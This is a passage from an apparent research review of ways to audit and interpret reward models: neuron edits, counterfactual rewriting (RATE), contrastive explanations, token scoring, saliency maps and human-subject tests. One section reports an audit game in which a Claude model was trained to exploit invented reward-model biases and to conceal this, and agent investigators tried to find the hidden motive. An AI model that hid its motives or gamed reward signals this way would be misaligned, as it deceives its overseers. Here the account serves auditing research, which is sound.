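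The edit had a clearer effect on GRM when the researchers used the model to choose between new responses. The share of preferred responses that were longer fell from 54.9% to 51.7%, and the share with more exclamation marks fell from 67.6% to 61.9%. Neither share fell for FsfairX, but the length-controlled win rate of a policy trained on the edited FsfairX's choices still rose from 37.8% to 39.5%. Since those choices were no less biased towards length, something else probably caused the improvement.

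For FsfairX, the experiment mostly shows that a neuron can correlate with length but have little influence on how length affects the score. Shinoda and colleagues found most of the correlated neurons in early layers. Later layers may use only some of what these neurons represent, or get the same information from other neurons.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* applied similar methods to broader goals. Researchers trained 54 small reward models on comparisons about helpfulness, harmlessness or both, then set the 10% of neurons most active on each kind of data to zero. In the harmlessness models, zeroing these neurons reduced accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and slightly improved accuracy on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness models, it reduced accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about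 5. The researchers conclude that these neurons support one goal and inhibit the other.

General damage to the models could produce the same pattern. The harmlessness models preferred refusals almost everywhere, so they chose correctly on 99.0% of offensive requests but only 5.8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. After the edit, these figures were 71.6% and 32.8%, both closer to the 50% expected from random choice. Most of the other results also moved towards 50%. The edit shows that the neurons affect the score, but not that they represent harmlessness.

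The paper's patching experiment is more convincing. About half the neurons selected for either goal were selected for both. The researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons from a helpfulness model, and separately from a harmlessness model, into a model trained on both goals. All the models processed the same text, so the copied activity lined up word for word. The researchers recorded +1 when both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 when the directions were opposite. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for random ones. The same neurons can therefore push the score in opposite directions, depending on how the model was trained. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, which is little evidence of a conflict.

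### When an edit moves the bias

Reducing one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a policy with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. As the penalty increased, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that leaving out expressions of doubt makes a response shorter, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers.

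The paper also proves that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can rule out this outcome, even if the true quality of every response is known. The same edited reward can improve one policy and harm another, because the result depends on what each policy tends to write before training. Developers therefore have to examine the responses that an edited reward selects or produces, and measure properties besides the one they tried to correct. The paper surveys 30 published methods, none of which came with all of this evidence.

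Fein and colleagues carried out part of such a test. A small language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. For general prompts, they built new length directions from responses of the same kind. The edit reduced the average strength of correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. After adjusting for length, the edited version's picks beat the original's more than half the time for four of the five reward models, but only 46.2% of the time for AllenAI-Llama. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeBERTa's picks rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four models changed by 0.2 points or less. The tests didn't measure whether the selected responses had become more confident or sycophantic, so they can't show whether the edit moved the bias elsewhere.

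## Can feature weights be measured by changing the text and watching the score?

An auditor who can only submit text and read the score can't edit the network's internal activity, but can still run an experiment by changing one quality of a response, keeping the rest the same and comparing the two scores. This works for any reward model, including one with no named features. The main difficulty is that hardly any edit changes only one quality.

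### An effect or a correlation

Suppose the quality is length, and each response counts as either long or short. The auditor wants to know

effect of length = average of (score of the long version − score of the short version)

where the two versions of each response differ in nothing else. Statisticians call this an average treatment effect. If the reward is a weighted sum, dividing the effect by the average difference in length gives the weight on length. A neural network may reward length in some responses and penalise it in others, so the effect is then only an average over the responses in the test.

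Regression takes less work because it needs no rewriting. The auditor measures the features of existing responses and fits the weights that best predict their scores. But the fitted weights can be badly wrong when features occur together. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 3 to every good response and 1 to every bad one, regardless of length. The auditor has 100 long responses, 80 of them good, and 100 short ones, 20 of them good. To account for quality, the auditor uses a judge that labels each response good or bad and is right 80% of the time.

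| Responses compared | Average score, long | Average score, short | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.60 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Those the judge labels good | 2.88 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| Those the judge labels bad | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 |

Long responses score 1.2 higher on average, even though length doesn't affect the model's score. Accounting for the judge's labels removes only about a quarter of this difference. Half of the short responses labelled "good" are actually bad, compared with 6% of the long ones, so length still helps to predict the score. A regression on these data would give length and labelled quality the same weight, 0.88. Targeted pairs drawn from rated data have a milder version of the same problem, since they also rely on the ratings.

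A reward model that measures length exactly but quality only roughly can learn to reward length as a stand-in for quality, as a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows. An auditor who measures quality poorly could make the same mistake, because a regression of the model's scores could then find a positive weight on length even if the model doesn't reward it. Lengthening a response without changing anything else would raise the score only if the model rewards length.

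### Why one edit changes several qualities

Language models make such experiments affordable. *RATE*, a method that Reber, Richardson and colleagues published in 2024, prompts GPT-4o to rewrite responses, for example to make an answer longer and change nothing else. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice each cost about $60.

GPT-4o usually made the requested change, but it made others too. It corrected typos in almost every text, whatever the instruction. When asked to make a chatbot's reply more positive, it once replaced a request for clarification about the phrase "task rabbit" with an explanation of the service of that name. ArmoRM's score for the reply rose from 0.077 to 0.108, but this may be more because the new reply answered the question than because it sounded positive. Some qualities also don't suit some texts. After two rewrites for sentiment, a neutral question about folding clothes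 became one about whether they should be "frustratingly square".

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) uses the term "fat-hand intervention" for an edit that accidentally changes other relevant things, like a thick finger pressing two keys. Comparing the scores of an original text and its rewrite measures the effect of everything that changed.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues' solution is to leave the original's score out of the comparison:

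1. Take a response and record whether it has the quality, for example whether it is long or short.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite it to the opposite. A short answer becomes long.
3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the result back again. The long answer becomes short.
4. Subtract the score of the short rewrite from the score of the long rewrite, and average this difference over many responses.

GPT-4o has now rewritten both texts in the comparison, so both have correct spelling and tidy formatting, and the effects of those changes should cancel out. The two forum answers below, with ArmoRM's scores, come from the paper's samples.

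| Original answer | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of length from one rewrite | Effect of length from RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, about solid-state drives | 0.13385 | 0.17354 (long) | 0.16327 (short) | 0.17354 − 0.13385 = 0.03969 | 0.17354 − 0.16327 = 0.01027 |
| Long, about the website Digg | 0.13708 | 0.11329 (short) | 0.10987 (long) | 0.13708 − 0.11329 = 0.02379 | 0.10987 − 0.11329 = −0.00342 |

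The original answer about drives was an untidy list, and GPT-4o cleaned it up while making it longer. The second rewrite is short again but still tidy, and it scores close to the long version. Most of the apparent effect of length therefore came from something else that GPT-4o changed. Reber and colleagues print eight such answers, picked at random. The measured effect of length is positive for all eight and averages 0.019 with one rewrite, but it is positive for five and averages 0.002 with RATE. Eight answers are too few to estimate ArmoRM's length bias, but they show how much the measured effect can depend on which versions are compared.

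The researchers tested RATE on a feature that presumably has no effect on the reward model FsfairX's scores, which was whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6, and its second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for starting with a vowel, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives 0. Across the dataset, the estimates from regression-style comparisons and from single rewrites became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's stayed near zero.

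This is convincing evidence that rewriting twice removes errors that GPT-4o makes in both directions. The proof that RATE gives the right answer on average assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the quality being measured. Typos easily meet the first condition, but length may not. For example, GPT-4o might add a useful fact whenever it lengthens an answer and drop it whenever it shortens one. If the fact raises the score by 0.5 and length has no effect, RATE will give an effect of 0.5 for length. The estimate therefore measures the effect of whatever GPT-4o does when asked for a longer answer, and somebody has to read the rewrites to find out what that is.

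### How much of length bias is about length?

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models, including FsfairX and ArmoRM. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses gave a much larger effect of length than RATE did. The same kind of comparison also gave much larger effects for complexity and helpfulness, but it underestimated the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from poor measurement. They also tested a model from NCSOFT, whose developers had tried to remove biases found in FsfairX. Measured with RATE, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the model may have started to penalise complexity.

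This result and Shinoda and colleagues' finding that a simple length penalty made FsfairX more accurate can both be true, though they seem to conflict. FsfairX may overvalue something that long responses tend to contain, such as extra detail, and a length penalty would then help even if length itself had no effect. A developer who only wants more accurate scores may not care whether the model overvalues length or detail, but the distinction matters for predicting what a policy will learn. If the model overvalues detail, a policy can raise its score by adding detail but not by repeating itself.

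An average near zero can also hide large effects that cancel out. Fein and colleagues found reward models that penalised padding in mathematics while giving higher scores to longer responses elsewhere. An audit of length should therefore report results by type of prompt. It should also state how it measures length, since Shinoda and colleagues count characters, Singhal and colleagues count tokens, and RATE only distinguishes long from short.

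Two later studies use similar precautions. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a RATE-style instruction to lengthen a response while keeping its facts, stance and topic, then compares the result with another rewrite rather than with the original. *BiasReducer* (2026) combines rewrites with measurements of ordinary response pairs for seven qualities. It pools edits in both directions to estimate what all rewrites have in common, and keeps that part separate when it corrects the reward model.

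### Edits that reverse a preference

RATE gives an average for one quality, so it doesn't explain why a particular response won. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) looks for edits that reverse the model's choice. Wehner and colleagues apply a related idea to agents that act in an environment, using altered behaviours.

For each pair of responses, GPT-4o finds the words relevant to one of 15 qualities, such as harmlessness or clarity, and rewrites the passage around them to make the winning response worse or the losing response better. If the reward model's preference flips, the edit is a counterfactual ("if the answer had been vaguer, it would have lost"). If not, it is a semifactual ("even if the answer had been vaguer, it would still have won").

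Jiang and colleagues tested three small reward models, two based on DeBERTa and one on Pythia. On a dataset of harmlessness comparisons, they found edits to both responses that reversed the preference in 69% of pairs, compared with at most 26% for two methods that didn't target named qualities. On HelpSteer2, which has longer responses, they found such edits for 33% of pairs.

They then counted how often editing each quality flipped each model's preference. On the harmlessness data, when the edits made the winning response worse, the ranking of qualities by flip count differed greatly between the two DeBERTa models, with a rank correlation of 0.16. The newer DeBERTa model was most sensitive to harmfulness and to whether the response avoided answering. It was the only one of the three models whose developers had trained it on this dataset, so the method found a difference we would expect.

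It also found an unexpected effect when a user asked about betting on dog fights. The newer model correctly preferred a response that avoided the question, but making this response disrespectful to the user raised its score. Jiang and colleagues report a similar preference for disrespectful edits in two larger models.

A flip rate, however, depends on how close the pairs' scores are as well as on the size of the edit's effect, so it is not a weight. Suppose an edit always lowers the winning response's score by 1. It will flip every pair in which the winner led by less than 1. If half of the pairs in one dataset are that close and a tenth in another, the flip rates will be 50% and 10%, even though the effect is the same. Flip rates are therefore best for comparing qualities on the same pairs. Jiang and colleagues compare edited responses with originals, so any general polish from GPT-4o also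 helps losing responses win, whichever quality the edit was meant to change.

### Explanations that pass a rewriting test

The list of 15 qualities limits what contrastive explanations can find. He and colleagues instead trained a language model, RewardExplainer, to describe in free text what the higher-scoring response did differently. Another model then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A description passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. He and colleagues trained the explainer on these results, so it learned to produce descriptions that pass.

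The table gives the share of descriptions that passed in both directions on 300 new response pairs.

| Source of the descriptions | FsfairX | Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| RewardExplainer before training on test results | 32% | 27% | 38% |
| RewardExplainer after training on test results | 48% | 41% | 43% |

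Testing in both directions is a sensible safeguard because, if rewriting always raised the score, a false description would pass one test and fail the other. More than half of the best explainer's descriptions failed, and GPT-4o's failed more often, though they would probably have sounded reasonable too. The test checks only the direction of the change, so a behaviour that barely moves the score passes as easily as one that determines the outcome.

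From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six behaviours that seemed to raise the score without improving the answer: padding, formal wording, repeating the user's details, straying into related topics, sounding decisive and quoting precise levels of uncertainty. They retrained the model on pairs in which the worse response showed one of these behaviours, and its score on a benchmark that tests for them rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain didn't depend on targeting these behaviours.

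In another open-ended search, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model repeatedly propose and refine possible biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing or invented facts. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, an OpenAI method that uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a readable rubric. Like a regression, a rubric can match the scores of ordinary responses by relying on qualities that are only correlated with what the model rewards, so its criteria would also need to be tested by rewriting responses.

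### Scoring every one-word answer

If answers are short enough, an auditor can score every possible one instead of rewriting text. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten leading reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3.

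Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words about violence. The Llama-based model gave its highest score to "freedom" and many of its lowest to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves.

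They then scored about 7,500 people, things and concepts that visitors to a website had ranked by choosing between pairs. On average, a reward model ordered about 64% of pairs the same way as the human ranking, and two reward models ordered about 78% the same way. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it around 6,600th on average. ArmoRM gave its highest score to the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, so a model that ranks items differently isn't always wrong, but a difference of more than 6,000 places for an ethnic group deserves investigation.

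Changing the question showed that low scores don't always mean disapproval. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever instead of the greatest, many tokens that had scored badly before scored badly again, because they were poor answers to either question. Anyone inferring values from a list of scores has to distinguish tokens the model rates as bad from tokens that don't answer the question.

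The same group followed up the difference between "love" and "freedom" in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). They used 54 versions of the question and a psychological word list that distinguishes agency (such as "success" and "skills") from communion (such as "family" and "friends"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The original language models, before preference training, showed the same difference in how likely they were to use these words.

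To test the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. The difference was largest at the start of training. With 77,000 preference pairs, it shrank during the first third of training and then levelled off. Mitigating it took about 100,000 pairs, and models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that much data. Because only the starting model varied, this is strong evidence that some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was trained from rather than from the people who labelled the data.

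### Saliency maps and hand-made inputs

For images, auditors can calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score. A saliency map shows the results as a picture, with the most influential pixels highlighted. In effect, it gives every pixel a weight, but the weight applies only to small changes to that particular image.

Michaud and colleagues made such maps for the grid world in which their reward model had learned to reward the absence of a visible goal. The model received images from before and after each move. Computing the true reward requires both, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent is covering it. The maps showed that almost all the influential pixels were in the second image, so the model could not be using the correct rule.

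The maps didn't show what rule the reward model was using. The researchers guessed the rule and tested their guess on the hand-made grids with no goal or two goals. A grid with many goals received a negative reward, although the agent was standing on one of them.

They also trained reward models on Atari games and mapped the influence of each part of the screen by blurring one region at a time. In Breakout, the most influential region was usually around the ball, while in Seaquest it was the score display. Seaquest updates the displayed score when the player earns a reward, so the model could detect rewards from the changing digits. Breakout updates its display one step later, so the model had to rely on the ball. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score displays, the Breakout model's output stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became much noisier, which confirmed what the maps had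 suggested. But a policy trained on the noisy Seaquest reward still performed fairly well, as policies had in the grid world with two goals.

Many researchers interpret saliency maps without testing their interpretations. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain how trained agents play games. Of the 46 claims the papers based on the maps, only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims, such as that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, were too vague to test.

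Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The saliency map did highlight the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted or mirrored the bricks, the highlight did not move with the tunnel, as it should have if the agent had learned about tunnels in general. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them. Their experiments concern policies, but the objection applies equally to rewards. Blurring part of a screen also creates an image the game could never produce, so a model's reaction to it may reveal little about normal play.

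### Mechanisms and untested inputs

None of these experiments can identify the mechanism inside the model. The relay network described earlier gives every response the same score as the backup network does, so no change to the text can distinguish them. Measuring scores is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether padding raises them, but a developer who plans to edit the network needs to know which mechanism it uses.

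The results also apply only to the kinds of text tested. Suppose a score rises by 1 as an answer grows from 100 to 200 words, then falls by 1 for every further 100 words. An auditor who tests only answers of up to 200 words will find a positive weight on length. A developer who relies on that weight will expect a policy trained on this reward to write ever longer answers, but the policy would learn to stop at 200 words.

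Even a complete list of single-token scores does not show how tokens will score in combination. In Christian and colleagues' Gemma-based model, the best single token was "LOVE", with a score of 4.6. They then used a search algorithm to find high-scoring answers of two or three tokens to the same question. Some of these answers combined "LOVE" or "LIFE" with asterisks, the marks used for bold type, and scored above 9, about twice the score of "LOVE" alone.

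## Does reading the reward help people predict the model or find its faults?

To find out whether an explanation is useful, researchers have to give it to people with a task to do. For most of the methods described so far, only the researchers who built them have read the explanations.

### Three kinds of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* sorts tests by who takes part and what they do. The most demanding kind gives real users a real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the help of an explanation. A useful baseline is how well users do with explanations written by other people. A less demanding kind gives people, often non-experts, a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation and an input, or working out how to change the input to get a different output. The least demanding kind involves no people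 and measures a proxy, such as how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy matters, though they also accept them for immature methods.

Readers can do well on prediction tasks for reward models without using the explanation. If a reward model agrees with a reader's preferences on 80% of pairs, the reader can predict 80% of its choices by picking the response they like better. A fair test needs a group that sees no explanation and many pairs on which the model and a sensible reader would disagree.

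The main claims about readable rewards rest mostly on proxies:

| Claim | Evidence | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| A reward tree can reveal a fault (Bewley and Lecue, Kalra and Brown) | The researchers read their own trees, knowing what to look for | None with other readers |
| ArmoRM's named ratings make it interpretable | Accuracy on preference pairs | Proxy |
| SARM's features have readable meanings | GPT-4o's descriptions and consistency ratings | Proxy |
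| GPT-4o can tell which features concern safety (SAFER) | People rated 500 features from the same sample texts | Simplified task with people |
| RewardExplainer describes what raises a score | A language model rewrites responses to match each description | Proxy |

### Explaining small rewards to people

Sanneman and Shah have tested reward explanations on people, using small reward functions for robot-like agents. Their motivation, given in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), is that a person who can see what a robot has misunderstood about their goals can teach it faster. An explanation can list the reward's features and weights, or show the behaviour it leads to, such as the agent's best routes. It can also use abstraction, grouping related features and describing the groups.

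Sanneman and Shah compared many techniques for explaining rewards in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). As the number of features grew, people understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload. Giving them the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but they also reported a higher workload when they received full or nearly full information. Abstractions were the next most effective technique, and when there were many features, participants reported a lower workload with them and rated them more highly. These results are more encouraging for a reward with a handful of weights than for SARM, which can have 192 active features for one response.

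In a doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), Sanneman also varied how many tasks people had to do at once, and found a similar trade-off between complete information and workload. Sanneman tested four measures of how well a person understands a reward, which fell into two groups. One group measures knowledge of the features and weights, and the other measures knowledge of what behaviour the reward calls for.

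Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) took one measure from each group for *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. For feature ranking, participants put features in order of importance. Each order implies a set of statements such as "A matters more than B", and the score is

feature ranking = statements in both orders / statements in either order

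If the true order is A, B, C and a participant answers A, C, B, the two orders share two statements out of four, so the score is 0.5. For best demonstration, participants choose the route they think will earn the most:

best demonstration = 1 − (best reward − participant's reward) / (best reward − worst reward)

If the best route earns 5, the worst earns −3 and the participant's earns 3, the score is 0.75.

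Participants had to cross a grid of 25 squares, each with its own reward. The explanation was a heat map that divided the grid into one to eight regions. A map's complexity is the number of bits of information that knowing a square's region gives about which square it is, so one region gives 0 bits and eight equally large regions would give 3. Its distortion is the average squared error of the best guess at a square's reward, given only its region. For a region of two squares worth 1 and 0, the best guess is 0.5 and the distortion is 0.25.

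More regions usually mean less distortion. To vary the number of regions and the distortion separately, the researchers also drew maps that ignored the reward, such as vertical strips, which can be just as complex but much less informative. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Of the 51 people who completed the grid study, 45 gave usable data. The table shows rank correlations.

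| Grid | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Rewards that fall with distance from one square | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |

When the researchers combined the results from the two grids and allowed for differences between individuals, the link between complexity and workload was significant. A second study, with usable data from 45 participants, based rewards on colours. Distortion again predicted feature ranking, and complexity predicted workload, but distortion didn't significantly predict how well people chose routes. Sanneman and colleagues attribute this to the more complicated pictures in that study.

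The correlation of −0.97 mostly confirms that people can read the maps, because a map that puts squares with different rewards in one region can't show which square is worth more. The routes are better evidence because participants had to plan with what they had read. In both studies, though, people received explanations of a tiny reward function that the researchers had written and knew to be correct, so nobody had to find out that a reward was wrong.

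### Letting a person correct the explanation

Reading a reward could also help people repair it. Suppose a driver in the training data always stops for people walking dogs, and the data contain no dogs on their own. The data would then fit a reward for stopping for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object. A car could therefore learn not to stop for a dog on its own.

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, use explanations to choose between such rewards. Their procedure, REVEALE, has four steps:

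1. The learner estimates how probable each possible reward is, given ranked examples of behaviour, and picks the most probable.
2. A tester chooses a situation from the examples. The learner reports its reward there and how much each feature influences it.
3. The tester approves or rejects this explanation. After a rejection, the tester either supplies the correct influences or picks the better of two explanations, which come from two candidate rewards.
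4. The learner rules out rewards that conflict with the feedback and starts again, until every explanation passes.

In an earlier version, *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (2023), the person who provided the demonstrations also does the checking. Unlike someone who only watches the car, the tester doesn't need to imagine a case with a lone dog. The car's explanation for stopping for a person with a dog already shows a low weight on "dog".

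For a linear reward, the gradient (how much the reward changes when each feature rises slightly) is the list of weights, so one exact correction from the tester determines the whole reward. But a tester who could write down that list wouldn't need the learner. It is more realistic to ask the tester to pick the better of two explanations. If the explanations are random and the tester always picks correctly, each choice halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices would remove about 99% of them.

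Mahmud and colleagues tested this on five tasks whose training data contained misleading patterns or gaps. The learner received 64 choices between explanations for the three tasks with linear rewards and 256 for the two with neural-network rewards, AVNav and CoinRush. The table gives the average reward the resulting policies earned in new environments.

| Task and problem with the training data | No feedback | Choices between gradients | Choices between saliency maps | True reward |
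|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld: water was always in the same places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk: dogs were always with people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand: there was no lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav: roads with good phone reception also had more accidents | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush: coins and enemies had fixed colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

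Without this feedback, adding more examples of the same kind stopped improving accuracy after 128 examples for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks.

The DogWalk result shows that a tester can approve an accurate but incomplete explanation and end up with a worse reward. The saliency maps in this experiment showed the size of each feature's influence but not its sign, so testers could see that dogs mattered but not whether the car should stop for them. The policy did far worse than it did without feedback.

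The paper averages its results over 60 random seeds and reports no human participants, so this is a proxy test. It shows that correct feedback on explanations contains enough information to repair these rewards. It does not show that people can give correct feedback, particularly when they have to compare two lists of numbers from a neural network.

### Showing an alternative path

People may find behaviour easier to judge than lists of influences. Wehner and colleagues explain a reward by showing part of an agent's path next to an alternative that starts from the same point, with the average reward for each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the other lane, a reader can guess that the reward penalises swerving.

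There are far too many alternatives to show them all, so the method scores each one on six criteria:

| Criterion | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward between the two paths |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings |
| Diversity | Lengths, starting times and directions of change unlike those in earlier explanations |
| State importance | A starting point where the policy strongly prefers some actions to others |
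| Realisticness | A higher average reward than the original path, since a trained policy would be more likely to take such a path |
| Sparsity | Short paths |

Total quality is a weighted sum of these scores after rescaling. The criteria conflict. For example, longer and less similar paths tend to differ more in reward, which improves validity but worsens sparsity and proximity.

The search for a good alternative is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to choose moves. It builds an alternative from each step of the original path, one action at a time. It runs ten trials before choosing each action. Each trial follows a promising or little-explored branch of possible actions, adds a new action, continues at random until the path ends and calculates the quality of the result. The search uses that quality to update the estimated value of the actions along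 the branch. After the ten trials, it takes the action with the highest estimate, and stopping is always one of the available actions. The search keeps the best alternative from any starting step and pairs it with an equally long stretch of the original path.

Wehner and colleagues tried this on a grid world in which an agent rescues seven people from a burning building, with a reward learned from 1,000 demonstrations. The search produced explanations with an average quality of 1.44 and took about 15 seconds for each. A simpler method, which departs from the original path for three steps and then follows the policy, averaged 1.32 and took about 5 seconds. Random alternatives averaged 1.10 and took almost no time.

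### A network in place of a reader

To test whether the explanations were informative, the researchers trained a small neural network on 800 of them in place of a human reader. The network received 46 hand-made measurements of each path, such as how many people the agent had saved and its average distance from the fire extinguisher. It then predicted the average reward of new paths and the difference in reward between two paths. Its predictions were best when it was trained on the tree search's explanations and much worse when it was trained on random ones. Even the best predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real rewards, so they accounted for little more than a third of the variation in those rewards.

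A stand-in like this is good for comparing methods. The same network learned from the same number of explanations each time, so better predictions mean that one method's explanations contained more usable information. But a good result wouldn't prove that people would predict well, because a person would not study 800 explanations and would have to notice what mattered in each path without being given 46 relevant measurements. A poor result wouldn't prove that people would fail either, since the measurements leave out detail and people already know why somebody might reward a rescue.

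Testing with a stand-in may also lead researchers to choose the wrong explanations. Putting more weight on short paths hardly helped the network, but Wehner and colleagues point out that people can compare only a few features at once and may well need short paths. When they replaced the network with a linear model, the most helpful criterion for the tree search changed from validity to realisticness. Because the result depends on the stand-in, neither one is a safe guide to what people need. The researchers call for a study with human users, and for tests on more than one reward.

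### Planting a fault

In the strongest design, researchers train a known fault into a model, let some investigators use the tool while others work without it, and count how many in each group find the fault. This design is strongest because an explanation that merely sounds convincing won't help investigators find the fault.

Anthropic used this design in 2026 to test natural language autoencoders. In these autoencoders, one language model describes a hidden state in text, and another tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Training improves both models until the rebuilt version is close to the original.

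The model under investigation was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained it on documents about an invented study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the study listed a preference for chocolate. To win, an investigator had to discover the common motive behind these behaviours.

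The investigators were AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They could question the model, and some could also use the new autoencoders, sparse autoencoders or a search of the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), without access to the training data, agents with the new autoencoders won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without them won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the motive, and didn't reliably improve the win rate in any condition.

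This is good evidence that the tool helps with a hard task, though most of the investigations still failed. The benefit was also narrow, as the tool didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. Agents that could search only the pretraining documents did well without it, because they quickly found the invented study. Autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't reveal the motive. The descriptions can also be false, and sometimes quote phrases that were never in the text.

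Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using a rubric that the researchers had adjusted to match their own grades on 22 reports. They added a clause crediting evidence from hidden states, which an earlier rubric had undervalued. The change is reasonable, but it favours tools that produce such evidence.

In these results, AI investigators examined a language model whose hidden motive was to please a reward model, rather than a reward model itself. The results are relevant to a developer who plans to use agents for audits, but they don't show that human readers would benefit. Shi and colleagues did plant faults in reward models by reversing preference labels, but they measured only the damage and didn't test whether anyone could find the cause.

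### A planted-fault test for named scores

A similar experiment could test a reward model that combines ten named scores, with a gating network to set the weights. Researchers would prepare three versions:

- In the first, they raise the correctness ratings of training responses that contain a precise percentage, so the "correctness" score learns to reward invented figures.
- In the second, they leave the ratings alone but train the gating network on medical questions where the longer response always wins, so verbosity gets a large weight on those questions.
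- The third has no planted fault.

Before recruiting participants, the researchers would rewrite responses to confirm that each fault changes the reward. They would also check that all three versions of the reward model are about equally accurate on ordinary preference pairs.

The investigators would be 180 engineers who work with preference data, randomly divided into three groups of 60. All of them could submit any text and see its total reward. The first group would see only that total, the second would also see the ten scores with their names and weights, and the third would see the same scores and weights with the names shuffled. Each engineer would spend an hour on each version, in random order, without knowing which versions were faulty.

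The main outcome would be the share of engineers who correctly describe each planted fault and supply a pair of responses that demonstrates it. A judge who doesn't know which group each engineer was in would compare their reports with descriptions written in advance. Researchers could test any reports of unplanted faults by rewriting responses, and count a report as a false alarm if the reward doesn't change as predicted. If 30% of engineers would find a fault from the total alone and 55% with named scores, groups of 60 would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

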